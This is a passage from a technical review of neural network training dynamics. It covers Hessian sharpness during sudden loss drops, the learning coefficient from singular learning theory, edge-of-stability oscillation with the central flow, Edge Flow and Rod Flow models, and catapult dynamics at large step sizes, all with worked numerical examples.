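| Start | 5 | 3, 3, 1, 1, −1, −1, −3, −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Strong feature learned | 0.5 | 6, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 | 6 | 12 |
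| Both learned | 0 | 6, 4, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 16 |

During the first drop, sharpness dips to 2 and then climbs to 6. During the second, it stays at exactly 6 throughout, because the strong feature determines it and no longer changes. The trace, however, rises from 12 to 16. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trace of a two-layer linear network like this one is twice the sum of all the squared weights. The eigenvalue of −1 also disappears. It belonged to the direction along which the weights left the second plateau, and once they have moved down it, no downhill direction remains.

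Adding weaker features would give the same result. According to *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), the strongest feature alone determines the sharpness of a trained linear network whose layers contribute equally to each feature's strength. The strongest feature here has strength 3. With two layers, the sharpness is twice that strength, or 6, and with three layers it is 3 · 3^(4/3), or about 13. Training from a tiny start learns the strongest feature first, so every later drop in the loss leaves sharpness unchanged.

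That conclusion depends on the whitened inputs. Suppose the two inputs have variances 3 and 0.1, and the correct answer multiplies them by 1 and 10. The features have the same strengths as before (variance times multiplier, so 3 and 1), and the network learns them in the same order. The loss drops from 6.5 to 5 and then to 0. The sharpness is again 6 after the first drop, but 33 after the second. To fit the weak second input, the network needs large weights in front of the second output, and those weights would magnify any leak of the strong first input into that output. Rosenfeld and Risteski described the same effect for outliers, but here it appears all at once instead of gradually.

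Andrew Saxe and co-authors worked out how learning splits into separate features in 2013. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) traces how later studies extended this to training that stays near one saddle after another, with the network becoming more complex at each move. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves how long each stage takes. As the scale ρ of the starting weights shrinks, the time spent near each saddle grows like log(1/ρ), while the time to move to the next does not grow. At each plateau, the network computes the best approximation of the target that uses only the features learned so far.

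The steps still appear with mini-batch noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) tested a six-layer linear network that had to learn five features. Full-batch descent learned them in order of strength, and mini-batch descent went through the same stages but took longer over each feature. There are fewer proofs for ordinary networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, and calls the full course of training in deeper networks an open problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that in realistic Transformers, the link between saddles and the sudden specialisation of attention heads (the parts that choose which earlier words to use) is not yet fully established.

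### Curvature measured across real drops

Few experiments have followed the Hessian through a sudden drop in the loss of a nonlinear network. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) introduces a task for this purpose. Each short string of characters has K possible answers, and a two-character selector in the input determines which one is correct. A Transformer with about 600,000 weights, trained with the Adam variant AdamW, learned within a few hundred steps which K answers went with each string. It then gave those answers equal probability, regardless of the selector. This prediction has a loss of log K, which is 3.0 for K = 20. The loss stayed at that level for thousands of steps, then fell to nearly zero.

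For K = 20, the Hessian's eigenvalues were as follows:

| Stage | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | about 2.8 | about −0.005 |
| Drop | 30 to 80 | not reported |
| After convergence | not reported | about +0.0001 |

As in the two-weight network, the plateau is a saddle and the drop brings a large rise in sharpness. In the two-weight network, the downward curvature at the saddle was as large as the upward curvature, and the plateau was long only because the weights started so close to the saddle. But in the Transformer, the downward curvature is about 560 times smaller than the upward curvature. With plain gradient descent at its largest stable step size, 2/2.8 or about 0.7, the distance from such a saddle would grow by only 0.36% per step and take nearly 200 steps to double.

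When Sahasrabudhe raised the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, the plateau grew from 2,100 steps to 7,550, whereas gradient flow near a saddle predicts a shorter plateau. Sahasrabudhe argues that mini-batch noise mostly shakes the weights along the steep directions, which keeps them from lining up with the shallow direction that leads off the plateau. Consistent with this, successive weight movements were almost unrelated in direction during the plateau and strongly aligned during the drop. But Sahasrabudhe did not measure the noise along each direction, and most of the runs used a single random seed, although the length of the plateau typically varied by about a third between seeds.

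It is less clear why sharpness jumps. Sahasrabudhe attributes the jump to rapid changes in the weights, but how fast the weights move doesn't by itself determine the curvature where they end up. A more specific cause may be the factor p(1 − p) that cross-entropy contributes to the curvature, where p is the probability of the correct answer. This factor is about 0.05 for an even guess among 20 answers, rises to 0.25 when p reaches one half, and then falls to zero as p approaches 1. The output presumably becomes more sensitive to the weights at the same time, and the two effects together could produce a sharp peak. The plateau measurements support this explanation. For an even guess among K answers, the factor is close to 1/K when K is large, and the largest eigenvalue fell about as fast as 1/K, from 9.8 at K = 3 to 0.95 at K = 36, although the amount of training data also grew with K. If this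 explanation is right, sharpness should collapse once the loss is near zero. Measuring the largest eigenvalue of the converged network would have tested this.

The small positive eigenvalue after convergence is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sahasrabudhe takes it as a sign that training had reached its first true minimum, but the estimate may be too high. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest size, so the usual way to get the smallest one is to subtract the largest from all of them first. If the largest is 2.8, eigenvalues of −0.005 and 0 become −2.805 and −2.8, and 50 rounds favour the lower one by only about 9%. An unfinished estimate always lies above the true smallest eigenvalue, so a negative reading on the plateau proves that there is a downward direction, but a slightly positive reading at the end does not rule one out.

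Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked both the trace and the largest eigenvalue over a much longer run. Their Transformer, with about 50,000 weights, had to predict the next output in a series of input and output pairs produced by a hidden linear rule. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to infer the rule from the pairs. Both curvature measures rose during the first half of this stage, began to fall around step 20,000, and turned upward again around step 120,000.

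This is a relaxation. The loss was squared error, whose ℓ″ is constant, so growing confidence can't explain the relaxation, though it might in Sahasrabudhe's task. Hoogland and colleagues do not identify the cause. The change was also slow by comparison, taking tens of thousands of steps, so their run is better evidence about stages of learning than about sudden drops.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known drop in a language model's loss, but it reports no Hessian measurements. The model was BERT, a 12-layer network that fills in masked words. Its loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, long after the learning rate had finished its initial increase at step 10,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly specialised in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Somewhat later, the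 network began to pass tests of grammar.

Chen and colleagues also penalised attention between grammatically linked words throughout training. Neither change then appeared clearly, and the loss after 100,000 steps was 2.02 instead of 1.77. This is good evidence that the new attention pattern caused much of the drop. The two Hessian studies establish less about what caused the drops they observed.

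Their main complexity measure was the intrinsic dimension of the network's internal summaries of the texts, roughly the number of independent ways those summaries vary. It declined for most of training but rose between the change in attention and the change in grammar scores. Their second measure, the squared length of the gradient, rose sharply in the same window and then declined slowly.

Neither intrinsic dimension nor the squared gradient can substitute for sharpness. Intrinsic dimension describes the summaries, not the loss surface. The squared gradient is even less informative about a drop, because under gradient flow it equals the speed at which the loss falls. It therefore peaks during a steep drop whatever the curvature does. In the two-weight network it peaks at z = ⅓, where the loss falls fastest, while the sharpness is decreasing.

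Several studies find that the network changes internally before the loss changes much. Sahasrabudhe's network began to use the selector roughly halfway through the plateau. In small Transformers trained on tasks such as sums over a moving window, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that attention moved gradually towards the right pattern before the loss dropped. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) found the same order in networks set up to change their features strongly, where the last layer's features lined up with the task while the loss was still near a saddle. Similarly, the two-weight network's output grows ten-thousandfold while the loss changes by 2%.

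In grokking, a related but distinct case, the network fits its training data early and its accuracy on new data jumps much later, so the training loss has no comparable drop at the jump. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) tracked the lowest Hessian eigenvalue in such runs, which reached about −63 with strong weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) and −17 with weak weight decay. Without weight decay the curvature was still negative, but grokking never occurred. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) measured how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. This dependence began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before the jump, but it also grew 30- to 50-fold on tasks where the jump never happened, so it isn't a reliable warning.

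### Counting the directions that matter

The local learning coefficient also often changes at a sudden drop. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor, and λ is the coefficient. For one weight with loss ½ax², the settings within ε lie between ±√(2ε/a), so their volume is proportional to √ε and λ is ½ whatever the curvature a. A weight with loss x⁴ contributes ¼, and a weight with no effect contributes nothing. Twice the coefficient is thus an effective count of the directions in weight space that affect the loss.

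A wide linear network shows how this count can jump. In such networks the coefficient is half the codimension, as *From Global to Local* (2025) explains. The codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of weight settings that compute the same map. Suppose that W₁ and W₂ are ten by ten, which makes 200 weights, and that the target again has features of strength 3 and 1. The settings that compute zero form a set of 125 dimensions, so 75 directions matter. Learning one feature raises the number to 80, and learning the second raises it to 84:

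| Features learned | Learning coefficient | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 40 | 6 |
| 2 | 42 | 6 |

The coefficient jumps at the second drop, but sharpness doesn't. The coefficient is defined only at a minimum, so these figures are calculated as if the map computed at each plateau were the target. The coefficient doesn't always jump when the loss drops. With the 2×2 matrices used earlier, it rises from 1.5 to 2 at the first drop and stays at 2 at the second.

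Sharpness and the learning coefficient also don't determine each other at a single point. The losses 50x² and ½x² have sharpness 100 and 1 but the same coefficient. The losses x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin, but their coefficients are ½ and ¼. *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an online introduction to the subject, uses similar examples to argue that flatness, as measured by the Hessian, is a poor guide to how much low-loss volume surrounds a solution.

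In the linear-regression Transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, the estimated coefficient was still rising after step 20,000, when the curvature had already begun to fall. They divided training into stages at the four points where the coefficient levelled off, only one of which showed up in the Hessian measures. From step 40,000 to step 320,000 the coefficient fell, while predictions on typical inputs kept improving. The theory of successive saddles cannot account for this fall, because it describes a network that only grows more complex. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) also links grokking to a fall in the coefficient, as the network moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one.

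All these values are estimates, made by running a noisy version of gradient descent around the current weights and recording how far the loss rises on average. Hoogland and colleagues got stable curves by keeping the search close to its starting point, but they consider it an open problem why the method works at weights that are not a minimum. If the search moves to a place with much lower loss, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient.

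## Full-batch training at the stability threshold

With a small enough step size η, sharpness can rise until training ends. At ordinary step sizes, it reaches 2/η first, and a quadratic model of the loss then predicts that the weights will swing more and more widely until training fails. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that in real networks the weights start to swing as predicted, but the swings stop growing. Sharpness then stays near 2/η while the loss keeps falling unevenly for the rest of training. They named this regime the edge of stability.

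### One run through its events

In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues followed this regime step by step in a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They trained it on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and a step size of 0.01, which puts the stability threshold at 200.

Sharpness rose for about 2,900 steps and then passed 200. The weights began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector, a little farther each time, until the jumps were large enough to push the loss up. Then sharpness fell quickly to well below 200. The jumps shrank, sharpness slowly climbed again, and the cycle repeated, so a plot of sharpness looks like a sawtooth. Around step 3,600 the second-largest eigenvalue also reached 200, and from then on the weights oscillated along two directions at once.

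When Cohen and colleagues trained their small tanh network at the same step size in 2021, sharpness crossed 200 about 215 steps before the loss spiked. The oscillation grew over those steps, but at first it was too small to stop the loss from falling, as in the quadratic example with curvatures 20 and 1.

"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" reports the same pattern across many architectures and step sizes η. Sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, with a tiny gap under squared error and a larger one under cross-entropy. With Polyak or Nesterov momentum, it levelled off at the stability limit for that method. Keeping sharpness below the threshold takes much smaller steps and far more of them, as in the VGG-19 comparison.

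### Why oscillation lowers sharpness

The sharpness of a quadratic never changes, so the sudden drop must come from a higher-order term in the loss. Let w̄ be the point around which the weights oscillate, u the top eigenvector there, and x the current displacement along u. Expanding the gradient around w̄ gives

∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S + smaller terms

The term x·S·u produces the oscillation. It changes sign whenever x does, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The term ½x²·∇S, which comes from the third derivatives of the loss, doesn't change sign because x² is positive on both sides of w̄. Gradient descent subtracts η times the whole gradient, so each update also includes a step down the gradient of the sharpness, with step size ½ηx². Doubling the oscillation quadruples this step size, which is why sharpness falls so abruptly once the oscillation is large.

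The expansion produces the gradient of uᵀHu, the curvature along a fixed direction u. This gradient equals ∇S even though the top eigenvector turns as the weights move, because u is already the direction of largest curvature and turning it slightly has no first-order effect on the curvature. The equality fails when two eigenvalues tie for the largest.

The loss L = ½yx² − εy, with two weights x and y and a small positive number ε, illustrates the push. It forms a valley whose floor is the line x = 0, and y is both the position along the floor and the curvature across it. The floor slopes gently down towards larger y, so weights resting on it slide into narrower parts of the valley, and sharpness rises. When the weights bounce between the walls, which are steeper where the valley is narrower, the walls also affect the slope along y. That slope is ½x² − ε, so once x² exceeds 2ε, the downhill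 direction leads back to where the valley is wide. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) uses a slightly richer version of this loss as a minimal example.

### A model with two variables

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, turned this argument into a pair of update rules for the oscillation x and the excess sharpness y, which is S − 2/η:

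x_new = −(1 + ηy)·x

y_new = y + η·(α − ½βx²)

The rule for x multiplies it by 1 − ηS, as on a quadratic, with S written as 2/η + y. In the rule for y, α is −∇L · ∇S, the rate at which gradient flow would raise sharpness, and β is |∇S|², which converts the push down the sharpness gradient into a change in sharpness. The two effects balance when y = 0 and the oscillation has size δ = √(2α/β).

With η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000, sharpness would rise by 1 per step without oscillation, and the balance point is δ = 0.01. The table below shows the result of applying the rules from x = 0.001 and a sharpness of exactly 200. The last column, x²/η, is the amount by which the oscillation raises the loss.

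| Step | Sharpness | Size of oscillation | Loss added by oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.0 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 209.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 219.0 | 0.0058 | 0.0033 |
| 24 | 220.5 | 0.0119 | 0.0141 |
| 28 | 213.9 | 0.0240 | 0.0576 |
| 31 | 194.8 | 0.0306 | 0.0938 |
| 34 | 173.7 | 0.0198 | 0.0392 |
| 37 | 169.6 | 0.0072 | 0.0052 |
| 40 | 171.7 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 181.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |

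In the Vision Transformer run, sharpness follows a sawtooth pattern. It rises for 24 steps, falls by 51 over the next 13, and then rises by about 1 per step, returning to 200 near step 69.

The swing is lopsided, 20 above the threshold and 30 below it, because the example takes rather coarse steps. Damian and colleagues also wrote the model as a pair of differential equations, in which the quantity

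z − ln z − 1 + y²/α, with z = (x/δ)²

never changes. At the start z is 0.01 and y is 0, so the quantity equals 3.62. When z reaches 1, y² must therefore be 362, and sharpness swings evenly between 181 and 219. The step-by-step version overshoots this because each update relies on the previous values, so the push on sharpness always arrives a step late. Its cycles also widen. By the time sharpness is back at 200, the oscillation has shrunk to about 0.00002, far below where it began, and the second climb goes past 230.

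In the experiments of Damian and colleagues on real networks, however, the cycles died down after a few rounds and the oscillation settled at the balance point. Berthier found that adding an x³ term to the minimal loss reproduces this damping. The x³ term makes one side of the valley steeper than the other, so at the threshold the update becomes x_new = −x − bx² for some constant b. Applying it twice gives roughly x − 2b²x³, which is slightly smaller in magnitude than x whatever the sign of b. Larger oscillations shrink more, which removes energy from the cycle.

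The model also predicts the size of the first cycle. A smaller oscillation at the crossing takes longer to grow, and sharpness climbs higher in the meantime. In the differential equations, starting at x = 0.00001 instead of 0.001 nearly doubles the swing, from 19 to 36. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) tested this in a simulation of gradient descent on a small three-layer network, using different minimum sizes for the oscillation. Larger minimum sizes reduced the overshoot in sharpness and the first loss spike but did not change the later course of training.

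The full model is well supported where its assumptions hold. Damian and colleagues measured α and β along the path instead of fixing them, then compared the model's predictions with real runs of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer that classified sentences. The predicted loss, sharpness and distance from the smooth path closely matched the measured values. For some runs, especially with the logistic loss, Damian and colleagues needed a more general version of the equations because the fourth derivatives were too large to ignore.

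Damian and colleagues' theorem guarantees the predictions only for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α), which is on the order of one cycle. It also requires the second eigenvalue to stay well below the threshold, and in the Vision Transformer this condition fails about 700 steps after the regime begins. The theorem assumes that α is positive as well. Damian and colleagues explain what stops the rise in sharpness but not why it rises.

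### Whether loss and sharpness move together depends on the window

In the two-variable run, the oscillation grows while sharpness is above the threshold of 200 and shrinks once sharpness falls below it. The loss therefore peaks around step 31, just as sharpness crosses the threshold, and recovers only after that.

From steps 24 to 31, the loss rises while sharpness falls. Both then fall quickly until step 37, as the oscillation's contribution to the loss drops from 0.094 to 0.005. After step 37, sharpness rises again while the loss keeps falling, as they do before the threshold. The oscillation now adds almost nothing to the loss, and the network keeps reducing it through steady progress along other directions, which the two-variable model leaves out. Over several cycles, the loss falls a long way while sharpness changes little overall.

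A sudden drop in both loss and sharpness may be only the end of a spike. If it is, the gradient along the top eigenvector should change sign from one step to the next, and sharpness should return to 2/η. The late fall in sharpness under cross-entropy in the small-step runs has neither feature.

Berthier's analysis gives a rough idea of how wide these windows are. Berthier models the loss as a steep valley with a gentle slope of relative size ε along its floor, and finds three timescales as ε becomes small. The weights cross the valley at every step, a self-stabilisation cycle takes a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε, and movement along the floor takes a number proportional to 1/ε. If ε is 0.0001, a cycle takes on the order of 100 steps and visible progress along the floor takes on the order of 10,000. An average over a few hundred steps would then smooth out the cycles but still show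 the progress.

### The central flow

Averaging over the cycles is also the easiest way to predict where training goes. When k eigenvalues are at the threshold, the detailed motion involves on the order of k² interacting quantities and is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore derived an equation for the averaged path alone, which they call the central flow.

For one unstable direction, the derivation starts from the expanded gradient. Averaged over the oscillation, x is zero and the term x·S·u disappears. The average of x² is not zero. If σ² stands for that average, the averaged weights follow

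dw/dt = −η·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

where one unit of time is one step of gradient descent. This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, and σ² sets the strength of the penalty. To find σ², Cohen and colleagues use the observation that sharpness stays at 2/η. By the chain rule, sharpness changes along this path at the rate

dS/dt = η·(−∇L · ∇S) − ½ησ²·|∇S|²

Setting the rate to zero leaves only one possible value:

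σ² = 2·(−∇L · ∇S)/|∇S|²

In the symbols of the two-variable model this is 2α/β, or δ², the square of the balance point. The two match because sharpness returns to its starting value over a full cycle. Whatever the shape of the cycle, the oscillation's downward pushes must therefore cancel the total rise that gradient flow would have produced. Gradient descent applies this push in bursts, while the central flow applies the same total evenly. In the worked example σ² is 0.0001, and the oscillation adds 0.01 to the loss on average and nine times as much at the top of the spike.

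Putting the value of σ² back into the equation for the weights gives

dw/dt = −η·(∇L − n(n · ∇L)), where n = ∇S/|∇S|

The bracket is the gradient of the loss with its component along ∇S removed. The central flow therefore lowers the loss as gradient flow does, but without the part of the movement that would raise sharpness. Its path reaches the boundary of the region where S ≤ 2/η and moves along it. If gradient flow would lower sharpness at that point, no oscillation is needed to hold sharpness down, so σ² is zero and the path moves back inside the region.

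This explains how the loss can fall while sharpness stands still. The loss along the central flow changes at the rate

dL/dt = −η·(|∇L|² − (n · ∇L)²)

which is never positive. If a tenth of the squared gradient lies along ∇S, the loss falls at nine tenths of the speed of gradient flow from the same point. With millions of weights and one forbidden direction, most of the useful movement is usually still available. The step size then has two separate effects. A larger η speeds up the movement, and it also shrinks the region in which the weights can move, so it can change which solution training reaches.

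### Splitting the loss into two parts

The weights themselves are almost never on the central flow. They are on the walls of the valley, to one side or the other, where the loss is higher. A displacement x along the top eigenvector adds about ½Sx² to the loss, and S is 2/η at the edge, so the average loss that gradient descent reports is

average loss ≈ L(w̄) + σ²/η

L(w̄), the loss on the valley floor, falls smoothly. The rest of the loss comes from the oscillation and can rise or fall with its size. When an ordinary training curve jumps up, the oscillation accounts for most of the jump, and L(w̄) may have kept falling throughout.

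Other measurements also differ between the actual weights and the valley floor. The squared gradient, for example, is much larger at the weights, because most of the gradient points across the valley and reverses at the next step. So a large gradient at the edge of stability is poor evidence that much progress remains to be made.

When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². It describes how far the weights swing in each direction and how the swings are related. Cohen and colleagues require that no eigenvalue rise above 2/η, that the weights swing only along directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and that Σ be a valid covariance matrix. Imposing these conditions as the path moves forward determines Σ at each moment, and the added loss becomes the sum of the variances divided by η. The curvature along a direction can also fall back below the threshold.

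### How well it predicts real training

In the Vision Transformer run, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights, while gradient flow kept moving further from them. Just after sharpness reached 200, gradient flow was briefly closer, because the central flow starts to hold sharpness down at once, whereas gradient descent does so only after its oscillation has grown. Later, with three eigenvalues at the threshold, the central flow predicted the variance of the oscillation along each of the three directions, even though the oscillation itself looked erratic.

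Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison for six kinds of network, including convolutional and residual image classifiers, Transformers, an LSTM (an older design for sequences) and Mamba (a newer one). The image networks were trained on part of CIFAR-10, and the sequence networks were trained to sort. In general, the flow stayed close to the weights and accurately predicted the averaged loss curves. This strongly supports the idea that the oscillation affects the long-term path only through its variance. The match in weights is more convincing than the match in loss, because many different paths could produce similar loss curves.

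The central flow's predictions get worse as the step size grows. In extreme cases gradient descent diverged in the middle of training, which never happens under the flow. Very large spikes and ReLU activations also make the weights deviate from the predicted path. Errors were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, for reasons that Cohen and colleagues couldn't identify. Simulating the flow requires repeated estimates of the top eigenvectors and of third derivatives, so all tests used small networks and small data sets.

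The derivation is heuristic. It doesn't define precisely what the average is taken over, and it covers only full-batch training (adaptive optimisers need their own flows). It also assumes the observed plateau at 2/η to compute σ², so the central flow can't explain why the plateau exists. That explanation requires the feedback between x and y.

Berthier has since shown, with a formal expansion and not a proof, that the path of gradient descent approaches the central flow as the slope along the valley floor becomes small relative to the steepness of the walls. The cycles shrink in proportion to √ε. The argument assumes that the limiting path keeps sharpness at or below 2/η, and Berthier notes that this fails for some artificially constructed losses. The expansion also explains why, in real runs, cycles die down when one eigenvalue is at the threshold but persist when several are.

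### Why the curvature must approach 2/η

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, approaches the plateau from the loss instead of from the oscillation. Let d be one step of gradient descent, so that ∇L = −d/η. The slope of the loss then contributes −|d|²/η to the change over the step, and the curvature contributes ½r|d|², where r is the curvature along d, averaged over the step with more weight on its beginning. Together they give an exact formula:

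L_new − L_old = −½|d|²·(2/η − r)

A step lowers the loss if r is below 2/η and raises it if r is above 2/η. Unlike the bound from the quadratic model, the formula holds for any twice-differentiable loss and any step length.

Adding it up over a whole run gives a constraint on the curvature. The left side sums to the total change in loss, which is limited because the loss can't fall below zero. If E is the sum of all the squared step lengths, the average of r, weighted by |d|², must equal

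2/η − 2·(L_start − L_end)/E

In the two-variable example, oscillating at the balance point of 0.01 makes each step at least 0.02 long, so a thousand steps add at least 0.4 to E. If the loss has fallen by 0.5 over those steps, the weighted average curvature is at most 2.5 below the threshold of 200. Litman trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at four step sizes for 4,000 steps each, and the weighted average curvature approached 2/η in all four runs.

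Litman's result shows that long steps and a bounded loss are compatible only near 2/η. Litman presents it as an explanation of why training is driven to the threshold from any starting point, but it doesn't establish that. The formula forces r towards 2/η only if E keeps growing, and E keeps growing only if the steps stay long. In a run with very small steps, the weights come to rest, E remains finite, and sharpness can end far below the threshold without contradicting the formula. The steps stay long because sharpness rises, and the formula doesn't explain that rise. Litman acknowledges that the theorems don't predict how long the curvature remains near the threshold or how the loss falls there.

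### Models that keep the cycles

Because the central flow holds sharpness at exactly 2/η, it erases the overshoot and ringing at the start of the regime. Marion's Edge Flow keeps them. It has separate equations for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size. The centre moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation. The direction turns towards the top eigenvector, and the size x obeys

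dx/dt = (S − 2/η)·x

with time now measured as steps multiplied by η. Nothing in these equations requires sharpness to stay at 2/η. It settles there because a growing x pushes the centre towards lower curvature. The plateau is an outcome of the model, whereas the central flow assumes it.

Marion compared Edge Flow with gradient descent on a convolutional network, a residual network and a small Vision Transformer, using both squared error and cross-entropy. All six runs used 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes. Edge Flow tracked the loss and sharpness and reproduced the damped oscillations, though not always at their exact frequency. Marion also ran the central flow in only one of the six cases. In that case, the two flows stayed closer to each other than to gradient descent, so Edge Flow's extra detail at the start had little effect on the trajectory it predicted.

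Edge Flow can also separate the oscillation from the size of the centre's steps. When Marion split each of those steps into eight, the loss spikes at the start of the regime largely disappeared, but sharpness still settled at the threshold. At a step size of 0.4, where gradient descent on a small network diverged within a few steps, a version with four substeps kept training. Marion concludes that the spikes come from the centre taking a sharp turn in steps that are too large. The two-variable example only partly supports this, because the oscillation still adds as much as 0.065 to the loss with infinitely fine steps, down from 0.094.

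Regis and Chewi (2026) had earlier proposed, in *Rod Flow*, treating two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and tracking its midpoint and extent. Their first version matched the central flow's accuracy on three small networks, but only when started after the early turbulence had passed. Marion found that when it was started earlier, sharpness drifted above the threshold. Before the oscillation has grown, the ordinary slope of the loss determines the rod's length, so crossing 2/η doesn't set off exponential growth.

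Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, corrected this with a function that Litman had introduced. For two positions w and w′ it is

L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

Rod flow treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod, and uses a function of the rod's midpoint and half-length whose slope is zero exactly where gradient descent either stands still or jumps back and forth between two points. Moving the midpoint down this function and the half-length up it gives a flow that follows training as sharpness crosses the threshold 2/η. Setting the half-length to whatever value holds sharpness at the threshold gives the central flow instead. The corrected rod flow averages over the step-to-step jumps but keeps the slower cycles, while the central flow averages over both. Regis and Chewi derive versions for momentum in the same way. *Stochastic learning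 flow* (2026) adds mini-batch noise to similar equations for curvature and oscillation, which makes sharpness balance below 2/η.

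## A step size too large for the starting point

In the full-batch runs above, sharpness took hundreds or thousands of steps to reach the stability threshold, 2/η. Sharpness can also exceed the threshold at the initial weights. The first steps then overshoot, and in a quadratic model the loss would grow without limit. But in many networks the loss grows for only a few steps, then falls towards zero, and sharpness ends well below where it started. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, called this a catapult and explained it with a network simple enough to solve.

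### A network whose curvature can only fall

The network has one input, n hidden units with no activation function, and one output. For an input of 1 it computes f = u·v/√n, where u and v are the lists of n input weights and n output weights. The only training example has input 1 and correct answer 0, so the loss is ½f². Define

λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n

This is the squared length of the output's gradient, and therefore the top curvature of the Gauss-Newton part. It equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero, and elsewhere the two differ by at most |f|/√n. Gradient descent changes each list of weights by a multiple of the other:

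u_new = u − (ηf/√n)·v

v_new = v − (ηf/√n)·u

Multiplying these out gives two exact rules that no longer involve individual weights:

f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)·f

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)·(ηλ − 4)

While f² is small compared with n, the curvature λ barely changes and f behaves as it would on a quadratic. If ηλ is above 2, f flips sign at every step and grows. But as long as ηλ is below 4, every step lowers λ by an amount proportional to f². As f grows, these decreases get larger, and λ eventually falls below 2/η. f then shrinks.

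The table shows a run with n = 100, η = 1.25, and starting values f = 1 and λ = 2. The stability threshold is 1.6.

| Step | Output f | Loss | Curvature λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.48 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.94 |
| 3 | −2.90 | 4.19 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 5.84 | 1.67 |
| 5 | −3.10 | 4.81 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| 7 | −0.64 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

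The loss rises almost twelvefold in four steps and is close to zero four steps later. The curvature has halved, and it stays there.

Bouncing lowers this network's curvature by shrinking its weights. Each step multiplies the sum u + v by 1 − ηf/√n and the difference u − v by 1 + ηf/√n. If f alternates between c and −c, two steps multiply both by 1 − η²c²/n, which is below 1, so the weights shrink.

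When η is above 4/λ, which is 2 here, the factor ηλ − 4 is positive, so the curvature rises along with the output. With η = 2.5, the loss goes from 0.5 to 7.8, 74, 1,300 and 25 million in four steps. The loss can't keep growing like this when η is between 2/λ and 4/λ. If f kept growing, λ would fall by ever larger amounts and eventually become negative, which is impossible because λ is a sum of squares.

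The catapult lasts longer in wider networks. In a network a hundred times wider, f must grow ten times larger before the curvature changes noticeably, which takes about six more steps at this step size. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the width. If the width goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, the curvature never changes, and training appears to diverge at every step size above 2/λ.

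Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these ranges on deeper networks with squared error, including a fully connected ReLU network on handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Here λ is the top eigenvalue of the network's response matrix, and the step-size limits use its value at the start. For step sizes above 2/λ, the loss spiked and recovered in under ten steps, and λ fell below 2/η, after a brief rise in the Wide ResNet. The upper limit differed, because ReLU networks trained at step sizes up to about 12/λ. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU has its own way of lowering curvature. The lower limit follows from the stability threshold, but the upper one depends on the network and the loss. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that for a small ReLU classifier there can be no upper limit. From certain starting weights, with any sufficiently large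 step size, the first step raises the loss to a level proportional to η and the second makes it exponentially small.

### Adding a target that isn't zero

With a target of 0, the model has no progressive sharpening below the divergence limit. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, gave the same network a positive target y. With e = f − y for the error and an input of length 1, the rule for the curvature becomes

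λ_new = λ + (η/n)·e·(ηλe − 4f)

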